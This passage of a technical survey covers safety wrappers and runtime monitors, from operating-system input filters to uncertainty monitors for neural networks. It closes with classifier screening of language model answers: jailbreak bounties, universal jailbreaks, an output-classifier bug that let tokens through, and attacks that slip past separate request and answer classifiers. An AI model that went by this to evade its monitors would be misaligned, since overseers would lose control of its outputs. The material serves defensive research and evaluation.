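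De C. Guerra and colleagues say that a wrapper of this kind may not work for software that the rest of the system runs on, such as an operating system, or that people use directly, such as a word processor. They add that its success depends on how well the designers anticipate the component's behaviour, so the designers need to test the component before they write the constraints. The paper describes this testing as the hardest part of developing a wrapper.

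### How often mature software fails on invalid inputs

A wrapper that blocks bad inputs is worth building only if the component can't already handle them. The Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University measured how often widely used software failed to handle bad inputs. Kropp and colleagues tested up to 233 POSIX functions on each of ten commercial and free operating systems of the late 1990s. POSIX is a standard set of services that programs request from an operating system, such as reading a file.

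Ballista needs only the types of a function's inputs, not a specification of what the function should do. For each type, the researchers prepared a short list of ordinary and awkward values. The list for whole numbers included 0, 1, −1 and the largest number the computer can store. Ballista then tried the values in combination. The `read` function, for example, takes a file, a buffer (an area of memory) and a length. There were 13 values for the file, 15 for the buffer and 16 for the length, which gave 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 tests. Because functions share input types, 20 lists were enough for all 233 functions.

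A function passed a test if it neither crashed nor hung, so a wrong answer counted as a pass. Even by this lenient standard, 42 to 63 percent of functions failed at least one test, depending on the system. The average failure rate per function ranged from 10 percent of tests on AIX, IBM's system, to 23 percent on QNX, a system for real-time control. Three of the ten systems each had one function that could crash the whole machine.

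The researchers chose many of the inputs to cause trouble, so these percentages do not measure failure rates in normal use. Some failures are also hard to blame on the software. Two functions that jump to a given address in a program failed every test on one system, but the standard does not require them to recover from a bad address. Still, Kropp and colleagues argue that most of the other functions could have returned an error code instead of crashing. The operating systems have changed a great deal since 1998, so the percentages are out of date. The results still show that years of use had not made these products safe against inputs that ordinary users rarely send but that a bug elsewhere in a system can easily produce.

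The method is also useful for building wrappers. In nearly every case they checked, Kropp and colleagues could reproduce a failure with a short program containing a single test, identifying the exact input that caused it. They planned to build wrappers from these results in the project's next phase.

### Filters built from a known failure

If testing has found an input that crashes a component and the vendor has not fixed the fault, engineers can block that exact input, any input that meets the condition that causes the crash, or a whole class of similar inputs. For example, the `write` function copies data from a buffer to a file, and the caller gives the buffer's address and the number of bytes to copy. In Ballista's tests, `write` crashed on several systems when the address was null (meaning no buffer) and the length was above zero. When the length was zero, it returned normally whatever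 the other inputs were.

Say that the engineers first notice the crash with a null address and a length of 16. The *exact filter* blocks only that combination. The *condition filter* blocks a null address with any length above zero, and the *class filter* blocks every null address. They treat four possible calls as follows:

| Call | Without a filter | Exact filter | Condition filter | Class filter |
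|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null address, length 16 | Crashes | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Null address, length 17 | Crashes | Passes | Blocks | Blocks |
| Null address, length 0 | Returns normally | Passes | Passes | Blocks |
| Valid buffer, length 16 | Works | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The exact filter misses a failure at length 17, and the class filter wrongly blocks a call at length 0. The condition filter is right each time, but the engineers had to understand what made the call fail to write it.

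Let F be the set of inputs on which the component fails, and B the set that the filter blocks. The filter blocks every failing input if F ⊆ B, and it blocks no harmless input if B ⊆ F. For single inputs, these properties correspond to the soundness and transparency that Ligatti and colleagues require of an enforcer. A filter with both properties must block exactly the inputs on which the component fails, so B = F.

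This is impossible in even a slightly harder case of the same function. Suppose `write` also crashes when the program has already released the buffer's memory for other uses. The filter receives an address and a length, say address 5,000 and length 16. The same two numbers work before the program releases the memory and cause a crash afterward, so any rule that uses only the address and length must either block a harmless call or miss a failure. To catch every failure, the filter would have to block every address that the program might have released, which could prevent the program from writing anything.

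The engineers could solve this by having the wrapper keep its own record of which memory is in use. The wrapper would then have to intercept every request to reserve or release memory and keep the record correct at all times. This would make it a much larger program than one that only checks for a null address.

With a black box, the engineers also don't know F. Tests reveal individual members of F, and the engineers have to guess how far the failure extends around each one. Van der Meulen and colleagues note that most earlier work on protective wrappers assumed good knowledge of which inputs cause failures, and argue that engineers usually lack it. One of those earlier projects injected faults to test the core of an operating system, then built wrappers to catch the calls that had caused errors. Popov and colleagues agree that engineers should use known bugs in this way, because a vendor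 may not fix a bug on request, but they don't expect such filters to be enough for a complex system. A new version of the component may also fail on different inputs, so the engineers have to check the filter again after each update.

The best choice of filter depends on where the bad inputs come from. If one faulty machine keeps sending the same corrupt message, the exact filter solves the problem without blocking any useful work. It is nearly useless against an attacker, who can get past it by changing the length from 16 to 17. A class filter is a reasonable emergency measure when a crash would be serious and the blocked class contains little useful work. Once the engineers understand the cause, they can replace it with a condition filter that lets the harmless inputs through again.

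### Hiding what a filter blocks

A filter that blocks attacks can also help attackers, because anyone who can read its rule learns which inputs harm the component and can use them against systems that don't have the filter yet. Software updates have the same problem, since attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what the vendor fixed.

Black and Singh (2019), in *Opaque Wrappers and Patching*, looked for an *opaque wrapper*, which would block harmful inputs without revealing which ones they are. They report that hashing and Bloom filters, which are compact tables for testing whether an item belongs to a set, work only in very special circumstances. More advanced cryptographic techniques, namely zero-knowledge proofs, fully homomorphic encryption and oblivious transfer, don't help either.

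Hashing does little to hide which inputs a wrapper blocks. A hash function turns any input into a short code from which it is hard to recover the input. An exact filter could store only the code of the harmful input, compute the code of each new input and block any match, so someone reading the wrapper would see the code but not the input. But inputs of length 16 and 17 have unrelated codes, so the wrapper can hide an exact input but not a condition like "null address with any length above zero". If there are few possible inputs, an attacker can also find the blocked ones by running them all through the wrapper.

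Black and Singh see no way to build a general opaque wrapper, but they do not prove that it is impossible, and they hope the idea will prompt more research. For now, engineers who distribute a filter should expect attackers to study it, so giving it to some users long before others is risky.

### Faults in the wrapper itself

A wrapper is itself software and can contain bugs. In the boiler study, a mistyped limit for the drum level could shut down a healthy boiler or let a dangerous reading through. Anderson and colleagues accept this objection, and their best general guidance is to keep wrappers as simple as possible. Three years earlier, Popov and colleagues had warned that wrappers are not always simple. They argue that a wrapper is as prone to defects as any other program of similar complexity, and that it may also fail on the same inputs as the component it wraps.

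Mistakes are possible even in short wrappers. In de C. Guerra and colleagues' list of constraints, the oscillation check on a coal-feed request examines the air flow. Their sample code examines the coal feed, which is surely what they intended. The error is probably a misprint, but a programmer who followed the list would have built a wrapper that checked the wrong signal.

Van der Meulen and colleagues expect that, for many systems, the risk from bugs in a wrapper will be negligible compared with the risk from its rules, because a simple wrapper is easy to verify. Even a wrapper without bugs will miss failures that produce no cue and block harmless inputs that look suspicious. Bugs matter more as designers add more ambitious features, such as storing past inputs and replaying them after a failure. Designers may therefore choose *stateless* wrappers, which judge each input without remembering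 earlier ones. However, stateless wrappers cannot perform some useful checks, such as detecting oscillation or keeping a record of released memory.

In *New Design Techniques for Enhancing Fault Tolerant COTS Software Wrappers*, Chen and May (2007) tested what happens when the wrapper is faulty. Their example was software from a protection system that shuts down a power plant in an emergency. The wrapper receives three sensor readings of the same quantity and checks whether they agree. Depending on the result, it passes on the average of all three readings or of two of them, or reports that there is no valid value. Chen and May put faults into the wrapper's code, simulated 512 failures of the component it guards, and counted how many got past the wrapper.

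The experiments compared the original wrapper with a redesigned one that did the same job but organised its steps differently. They also tested pairs of each design, with different faults in the two copies, to imitate separate developers making different mistakes. The pairs missed fewer failures than the single wrappers, and the redesigned pair did best. Its structure spread the effects of faults more evenly across the possible inputs, so the two copies were less likely to fail together.

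So a second wrapper can compensate for some bugs in the first. But Chen and May counted only the failures that the wrappers missed. If either wrapper in a pair can block an input, the pair wrongly blocks every input that either would wrongly block alone, and engineers have twice as much code to verify. A second wrapper makes most sense where a missed failure would be far worse than an unnecessary shutdown, as in a power plant's protection system. Elsewhere, it is usually better to check one short wrapper thoroughly.

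## Blocking inputs a learned component may get wrong

Engineers who wrap the `write` function can eventually list the inputs that make it crash, but nobody can do this for a neural network that interprets camera images, because each output depends on thousands of pixels and millions of learned parameters at once. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who work on learned components for critical systems. Several had no failure model for these components, or account of how a fault inside one leads to a wrong output. One could not inspect the component because the supplier kept its design secret. Another, a functional safety manager, said, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?"

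The wrapper therefore has to estimate which inputs the learned component may get wrong. It computes a score for each input and blocks the input if the score crosses a threshold. The score may be based on the system's operating conditions, the input's distance from the training data, activity inside the network, or the network's uncertainty.

### Intended operating conditions

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work, such as daylight, dry roads and speeds below a limit. A monitor can use written rules to check sensor readings against these conditions, so it is much easier to verify than the network it protects.

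*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for a Renault factory, where a classifier judges photographs of welds. The engineers tested the classifier on artificially altered images and set limits on brightness and blur where its performance dropped sharply. An independent laboratory then tested the monitor on 11,000 images. Depending on the type of disturbance, it caught between 90 and 100 percent of the images with medium or heavy disturbance, but 21 to 32 percent of its alarms were for images with little or none. The laboratory did not count the classifier's mistakes, so these figures do not measure how many wrong judgements about welds the monitor would stop.

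A separate range for each reading also misses combinations. A landing speed that is safe in calm air may be unsafe in a storm, even if the speed and the weather are each within their limits. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded conditions instead. Each recorded condition xᵢ has an affinity with a new condition x, which is 1 if the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The monitor combines the affinities:

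αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The matrix Σᵢ sets how fast the affinity falls in each dimension. If a new condition has affinities of 0.5 and 0.4 with two records and none with the rest, its total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The monitor accepts the condition if the total reaches a threshold. If engineers also have examples from outside the domain, the method shrinks the reach of nearby records until it excludes every such example. The boundary can then follow complicated relationships between readings. But the method bases the domain on the conditions engineers included in the records, without checking whether the component gave correct answers there.

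### Distance from the training data

*Out-of-distribution detection* tries to identify inputs that come from a different source than the training data. A common method uses *features*, the numbers that a network computes in its last layer but one. Engineers calculate the average features μ_c of the training images in each class c, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around these averages. The *Mahalanobis* score of a new image is its distance from the nearest average:

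d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) stands for the features of image x. Dividing by the spread gives more weight to a deviation in a feature that varies little across the training images. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 4 adds 16 to the score when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.16 when it is 10.

The score works only if unfamiliar images have unusual features, and they may not. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, which it was certain to misclassify because "dog" was not among its possible answers. A randomly chosen dog had a more unusual score than a randomly chosen familiar image only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The network had needed only features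 that separate cats from vehicles, and dogs share those features with cats.

Li and colleagues identify another problem with larger networks. Most features are irrelevant to whether an image is novel, and they add noise to the distance. When they used examples of the novel images to select the most informative combinations of features, detection improved by more than ten percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so engineers can't choose them in advance without knowing what novel inputs to expect.

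### Unusual activation patterns

Many networks use neurons that output either zero or a positive number, so a monitor can treat each neuron as off or on. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, run the training images through the trained network. For every image that the network classifies correctly, they store the on/off pattern of one late layer under the image's class. If the network later labels an image "car", the monitor gives a warning if the image's pattern matches none of those stored for cars.

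Exact matching would reject too many images, so the monitor also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in up to γ neurons. With γ = 1 and a stored pattern of 001, it also accepts 101, 011 and 000. Cheng and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a layer of 40 neurons. The network misread 1.19 percent of the validation images. If an enforcer blocked every image that caused a warning, their percentages would give these results per 10,000 images:

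| γ | Images blocked | Errors caught | False blocks | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 100 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that with γ = 2 the monitor gives no warning on 99.4 percent of images, and that almost a third of its warnings are for real errors. But at that setting it catches only 16 percent of the errors. The strictest setting, γ = 0, catches 69 percent, while blocking the same number of images at random would catch under 8 percent.

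They also note that a warning always means that no correctly classified training image of that class produced a similar pattern. This certainty appeals to people who certify safety systems. But a warning does not establish whether the answer is wrong, and at every setting most of the digits that caused one were read correctly.

Other monitors keep different records. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a version that stores each neuron's lowest and highest values in training and checks for values outside that range. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) stores patterns from wrong answers as well as right ones, which allows a third verdict of "uncertainty". *TERMon* (2026) checks eight quantities taken from the input, the inner layers and the output against ranges learned for each class, and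 limits the share of normal inputs it flags. It then combines flags from successive inputs to detect lasting faults that no single input would reveal.

The choice of training examples also affects how well a monitor works. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) removed the training images that the network got wrong before building a range monitor. There were very few of these (127 out of 50,000 for one network), but they tended to be outliers that stretched the accepted ranges. Without them, the monitor's average detection coverage rose from 75 to 77 percent, and the share of its blocks that were correct stayed at about 68 percent.

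### The component's own uncertainty

A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability. The simplest uncertainty monitor blocks an input if the highest of these probabilities is below a threshold. With a threshold of 80 percent, the monitor would block an image rated 55 percent cat and 45 percent dog. Li and colleagues report that using the highest probability as a score is still competitive with much more elaborate scores.

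An *ensemble* consists of several networks that engineers train for the same task from different random starting points. The monitor averages their probabilities and measures how evenly the average is spread over the possible answers, a quantity called entropy. This total uncertainty has two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement between members

Suppose two networks both rate an image 50 percent cat and 50 percent dog. The average is an even split because each network's own prediction is evenly split. If one network rates the image 99 percent cat and the other 99 percent dog, the average is still an even split, but nearly all the uncertainty comes from disagreement. Disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, which a single network's probabilities cannot show. However, it is an unreliable sign that an input is novel,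 because more training data tends to make the networks agree. In an experiment by Li and colleagues with a related method, a larger training set made unknown classes harder to detect.

*Conformal prediction* uses labelled examples to turn such scores into a set of possible answers with a stated error rate. In the usual version, engineers set aside n examples that were not used in training. For each one, they calculate a misfit, which measures how badly the network's output fits the true answer. It can be, for example, one minus the probability the network gave that answer. They sort the misfits from smallest to largest and choose the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the error rate they will accept. With 99 examples and an ε of 5 percent, this is the 95th smallest. For a new input, the method keeps every answer whose misfit is no larger than the chosen one. If the new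 input comes from the same source as the examples, the set contains the true answer with a probability of at least 1 − ε, or 95 percent in this case.

A monitor could pass only the inputs whose set contains exactly one answer, but the 95 percent guarantee would not apply to those inputs alone. Suppose 400 of 1,000 inputs get a single answer. The guarantee allows about 50 of the 1,000 sets to lack the true answer, and all 50 could be among the 400. One in eight of the answers that passed would then be wrong. Christensen and colleagues apply the same kind of calibration to operating conditions, where ε limits the share of genuine in-domain conditions that the monitor excludes but does not limit the component's errors.

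### The error that remains

*Selective prediction* is the study of components that may decline to answer. Let A be the *pass set*, the inputs that the monitor lets through. The answered share c and the remaining error r are:

c = P(x ∈ A)

r = P(error and x ∈ A) / P(x ∈ A)

Suppose a classifier would get 50 of 1,000 inputs wrong. A monitor blocks the 100 inputs with the highest uncertainty, of which the classifier would have gotten 30 wrong and 70 right. The classifier answers the other 900, so the share answered, c, is 90 percent. It gets 20 of those wrong, so the error rate on answered inputs, r, is 20/900, or 2.2 percent, compared with 5 percent without the monitor. Blocking 100 inputs at random would have removed about five errors and left the error rate at about 5 percent.

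*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes r from the share of all inputs that end in an undetected error, which is 20/1,000, or 2 percent, in the example. If the monitor blocked another 400 inputs that the classifier would have got right, r would rise to 20/500, or 4 percent, even though the same 20 wrong answers would get through. A patient whose diagnosis the monitor accepted needs to know r, while a hospital planning for undetected mistakes needs the share of all cases.

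Moving the threshold traces out a *risk-coverage curve*, with the answered share on the horizontal axis and the remaining error on the vertical axis. The example's curve starts at the right-hand edge, where the classifier answers everything and the error is 5 percent. As the monitor blocks more, the curve runs left and down, passing through 2.2 percent error at an answered share of 90 percent. A random monitor would produce a flat line at 5 percent. A perfect one would block the 50 errors first, so its curve would reach zero at 95 percent and stay there. If the classifier were right on a share a of all inputs, the perfect curve would be:

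r(c) = 1 − a/c if c is above a, and 0 otherwise

Real curves can also turn upward on the left. If the 100 most confident answers include five errors, the error rate is back to 5 percent when the system answers only 10 percent of inputs. No threshold can remove these mistakes without also blocking most of the good answers. The choice of threshold depends on how much harm missed failures and false blocks cause.

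Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the gap between a real curve and the perfect one to five causes: inherently ambiguous inputs, a classifier too simple for the task, a score that ranks inputs badly, a small test sample, and imperfect training or changing conditions. They also explain that *recalibration*, a popular remedy, has little effect because it leaves the inputs in the same order. Recalibration adjusts a classifier's stated probabilities to match how often it is right, for example by lowering every 99 percent to 90 and every 80 percent to 70. The monitor would still block the same 100 inputs first, so the curve would not move. Improving the curve requires new information that changes the order, such as richer features or the predictions of several models.

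### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Detecting novel inputs is different from detecting inputs that a component gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this by brightening small photographs in steps. Their classifier was right on 94 percent of the originals, then on 80, 55 and 38 percent as the brightness increased. Nobody can say at which step the images become unfamiliar. If a novelty detector rejects everything from the first step onward, it wrongly blocks the 80 percent of images at that step that the classifier gets right. If it accepts that step, it misses the 20 percent that the classifier gets wrong. In either case, it accepts the 6 percent of originals that the classifier gets wrong.

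They then asked how much protection a perfect novelty detector would give. They paired each of three familiar image sets with nine kinds of unfamiliar images, including new classes, altered pictures and deliberate attacks, and ran two networks on each pairing, for a total of 54 scenarios. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate the perfect detector. Even when the unfamiliar images came from new classes, it typically missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors. It did worse on altered images and attacks, where it also blocked many correct answers.

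The 7 percent depends heavily on how many strange inputs the test contains. Suppose a classifier has a 5 percent error rate on familiar images, and a test mixes 1,000 of these with 1,000 images from unknown classes. The classifier makes 1,050 errors, and a perfect novelty detector catches the 1,000 on unknown classes, a detection coverage of 95 percent. Yet 5 percent of the answers that pass are still wrong, the same as if the classifier had received only familiar images and had no monitor.

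Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in the 54 scenarios. The ranking depended on whether the monitors were meant to catch errors or unfamiliar images. For example, the range monitor caught the largest share of errors but not of unfamiliar images, so an engineer who relied on novelty tests could choose the wrong monitor. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also judges monitors by the wrong answers they reject, whether or not the inputs are familiar.

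Real novelty detectors can miss many unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on 14 image networks, with thresholds that let through 95 percent of familiar images. On average, over 60 percent of unfamiliar images also passed. The unfamiliar images mostly showed things outside the networks' classes, so letting one through generally meant accepting a wrong answer.

Some of Li and colleagues' other results are less damaging for a monitor meant to catch errors. They criticise uncertainty scores for rating familiar photographs with several correct labels as uncertain, but blocking an ambiguous photograph may be sensible. In a language test, over 95 percent of the sentence pairs from an unfamiliar collection passed as familiar, but the network could have answered many of them correctly because the collection uses the same three labels as the network's training data. Li and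 colleagues also say that in many applications it is better for a component to cope with mild changes than to flag them.

### Monitors scored on damaged images and robots

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues is a recent comparison based on errors. It used the ordinary test images and copies with five kinds of damage at three levels of severity. The table shows some of the results for the check on image statistics and the check on the network's last layer.

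| Images | Network wrong | Image check | Internal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20% | Blocks 19%, catches 20% of errors | Blocks 11%, catches 20% of errors |
| Heavy fog | 29% | Blocks 95%, catches 96% | Blocks 17%, catches 27% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | Blocks 19%, catches 16% | Blocks 17%, catches 16% |
| Heavy random noise | 82% | Blocks 100%, catches 100% | Blocks 13%, catches 6% |

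The image check blocks nearly all images in heavy fog, although the network is still right on 71 percent of them. The designers had excluded fog from the intended operating conditions, so blocking these images is at least consistent with the specification. The frosted blur is more worrying because it nearly doubles the network's error rate but hardly changes the four image properties that the check measures. On blurred images, the check does slightly worse than random blocking.

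The internal check, which did best on undamaged images, fails badly on noise. Dario and colleagues explain that it depends on the network's own processing, so anything that disturbs the network also disturbs the check. It also examines only the runways that the network detects, so it may have nothing to check when noise hides the runway. They recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the internal check on the rest. This order would help with noise, but neither check catches much of the frosted blur.

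Results for robots are also mixed. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compares a novelty score with a forecaster, a monitor that learns to predict failures of a robot's control model and keeps learning after deployment. On the study's performance scale, the forecaster scored 0.073 higher than the novelty score on one set of simulated tasks and 0.057 lower on another, with no clear difference on a third. Adding the two scores beat the forecaster where it had done badly, but did not beat the novelty score alone. Engineers therefore need to test candidate monitors on their own component's failures, since a good result on one task may not carry over to another.

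### What a statistical guarantee assumes

Engineers usually want a limit on r, the error rate among the answers that pass. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from laboratory measurements, uses an algorithm that takes a target error rate and a confidence level and returns a threshold. Such a method must allow for chance in the test sample. In the example with 20 errors among 900 answers, the observed rate is 2.2 percent, but even if the engineers had fixed the threshold beforehand, a standard calculation would give them 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 3.2 percent. If they had tried many thresholds on the same data and kept the best, they would need to raise that limit further.

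Any such limit refers to a particular mixture of inputs. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, make this explicit by defining a network's error rate as a weighted sum:

error rate = Σ over x of 1{N(x) ≠ f(x)} × O(x)

The middle term is 1 if the network's answer N(x) differs from the truth f(x) and 0 otherwise. The weight O(x) is the *operational profile*, the probability that input x occurs in use. A change in the profile alters the error rate even if the network stays the same. Suppose that, after blocking, a component is wrong on 1 percent of the daytime images it answers and 20 percent of the night images. If 5 percent of the answered images are from the night, the error rate is 1.95 percent. If the operator adds night trips until half the answered images are from the night, the error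 rate rises to 10.5 percent, and a guarantee of at most 3 percent error based on the old mixture no longer holds.

Conformal prediction needs the calibration examples and the new input to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Successive video frames often aren't exchangeable because they resemble each other. For this reason, Dario and colleagues kept images of the same runway together when they divided their data. Their validation set had 1,458 images but only five runways, so it provides much less evidence about new runways than 1,458 independent images would.

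If engineers know how conditions have changed, they can recalibrate using new examples or existing ones reweighted to match the new conditions. But they may not know, because correct answers are rarely available during operation. Cheng and colleagues suggest watching for a rise in unseen activation patterns, which may mean that the network needs an update. Such a rise can indicate that a guarantee no longer holds, but engineers cannot determine the new error rate from it.

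An adversary can break the assumption on purpose. In the worked example, 2 percent of all inputs are errors that the monitor passes. An attacker who can try ordinary inputs and check the results would need about 50 attempts on average to find one, and could then send it repeatedly, raising the error rate on their own inputs to 100 percent. A more skilled attacker can make tiny changes to an image that mislead the network but keep the monitor's score normal. Researchers have built detectors for such attacks, but Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, warn that others have disputed the accuracy reported for many of them.

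A geofence does not have this weakness, because its guarantee covers every command the component could issue, however unlikely. A hard limit on what the component's output can do is therefore the safer basis for a guarantee when someone may choose the inputs.

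## Screening a language model's answers with classifiers

A language model's answers are hard to limit with a simple rule like a geofence, because no short program can distinguish an explanation of how nerve agents affect the body from instructions for making them. Developers who want to block the instructions therefore use a *classifier*, a second learned model that scores text for how likely it is to be harmful. Attackers will look for requests that get past the classifier, so developers also pay people to attack it and count how often they succeed.

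### From written rules to a harm score

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains classifiers from written rules. The rules, or *constitution*, list forbidden topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry. The permitted list keeps the classifier from blocking too many harmless questions. There are four steps:

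1. A language model with no safety training writes requests on each topic, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds *jailbreaks*, which are prompting techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.
3. Engineers train a language model on the results, together with ordinary harmless text, to produce a harm score between 0 and 1.
4. They choose the threshold above which the system blocks.

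In the last step, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds, each with one for requests and one for answers. They kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks in a test set without exceeding limits on false blocks. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percent more refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. If Anthropic later decides to forbid another topic, it can add the topic to the rules and generate new examples.

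An *input classifier* scores the request before the model answers, so blocking the request prevents any output. An *output classifier* scores the answer, and can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked harmless. Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still producing it, rather than holding it back until a classifier can judge the whole answer. Anthropic's output classifier therefore gives a new score after every *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model adds at each step, and the system stops the answer as soon as a score crosses the threshold.

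### Scoring an unfinished answer

A finished answer needs only one score, but an unfinished one gets a score at every token, and a single high score is enough to stop it. If s_t is the score after token t and θ is the threshold, the system blocks when:

max over t of s_t > θ

When one high token score is enough to block an answer, longer answers are more likely to be blocked by mistake. Suppose each token of a harmless answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a stray high score. If these chances were independent, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10 percent, chance of a false block. Anthropic's next system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reduces this problem by averaging the scores of 16 consecutive tokens in training and using a running average when the system is running, so an isolated high score has little effect.

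They also deal with a problem in the training labels. A label covers a whole exchange, but the classifier has to score the beginning before the rest exists. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph about chemistry, after which only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If training penalises errors equally at every token and both kinds of answer are equally common, the classifier learns to score the shared paragraph at 50 percent, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token by its score:

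w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the score before it is converted to a probability, and τ sets how much more weight high scores get. With τ = 1, a token that scores 2 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −4. The classifier can therefore keep its score low through the opening paragraph with almost no penalty and raise it when the instructions begin. In a harmless answer, the same weights put most of the penalty on the highest scores, the ones that would cause a false block.

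A classifier can correctly block an answer but do so too late, after the user has read something harmful. Sharma and colleagues tested for this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which their system blocked 96.7 percent. They cut off each answer at the point where the output classifier would have stopped it, and found that 117 of the shortened answers were already harmful. So about 1.2 percent of attempts succeeded despite a block, in addition to any harmful answers among the 3.3 percent that the system let through.

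In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) label each part of a conversation separately. If a user asks for help with a cyberattack and the model refuses, labelling the whole conversation "harmful" would teach the classifier to flag the refusal too. In three matched comparisons, classifiers trained with separate labels were better at finding which part was harmful, while those trained with whole-conversation labels were better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm. An enforcer that has to block one answer and allow the next needs the separate labels.

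### Anthropic's first classifiers

In the first system, separate classifiers screened the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that works on nearly every question in a field. Such a technique matters because someone without training would need reliable help with most of the many steps in making a weapon.

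The attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, the most successful attacker got answers to six questions across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the attackers' prompts through several versions of the system to compare its layers. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of the prompts, and safety training reduced this only to 14 percent. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2 percent, and the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent.

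However, the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. To make a practical version, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from a smaller model, extended the list of permitted topics and reset the thresholds. They tested this version against automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, built from techniques absent from the training data. The model refused more than 95 percent of these attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14 percent without them. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. This is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

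The classifiers added an estimated 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model. In a sample of traffic, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer was 607. The two classifiers were the same size, so processing inputs took about 97 percent of the screening compute.

The evidence for robustness and the evidence for practicality come from different systems. People attacked the prototype that refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, while the practical version faced only automated attacks. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

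One report in the original exercise also contained an apparent universal jailbreak that resulted from a programming error. The output classifier, acting as the monitor, flagged the answer, but the enforcer let the system send up to 128 more tokens. Engineers also have to decide what happens if a score arrives late. *Undercurrent* (2026), a software library for running checks inside a language-model server, lets them set a time limit and choose whether the answer continues or stops when the limit passes. Letting it continue risks missing a failure, while stopping it causes false blocks whenever the server is slow.

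### Judging an answer together with its request

When Cunningham and colleagues tested the first design further, they found attacks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless on its own. An output classifier that doesn't receive the request may be unable to recognise such an answer. An *exchange classifier* scores the request first, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model produces them, with the request as context.

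Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by counting *high-risk vulnerabilities*, which were attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the system with separate classifiers, and two in 226,000 queries to the one with an exchange classifier. The exchange-classifier design needed 50 percent more compute for screening because a larger classifier had to process the answers.

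Getting past the classifiers can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one attack on the first design, and to 32 percent under another. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two results suggests to them that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

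### A probe inside the model

To reduce the cost of screening, Cunningham and colleagues made use of numbers that the guarded model computes anyway. A language model produces thousands of these *activations* for every token it processes. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as its input, so it does not need a second language model to process the text again. Anthropic's probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

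p_t = σ(w · a_t + b)

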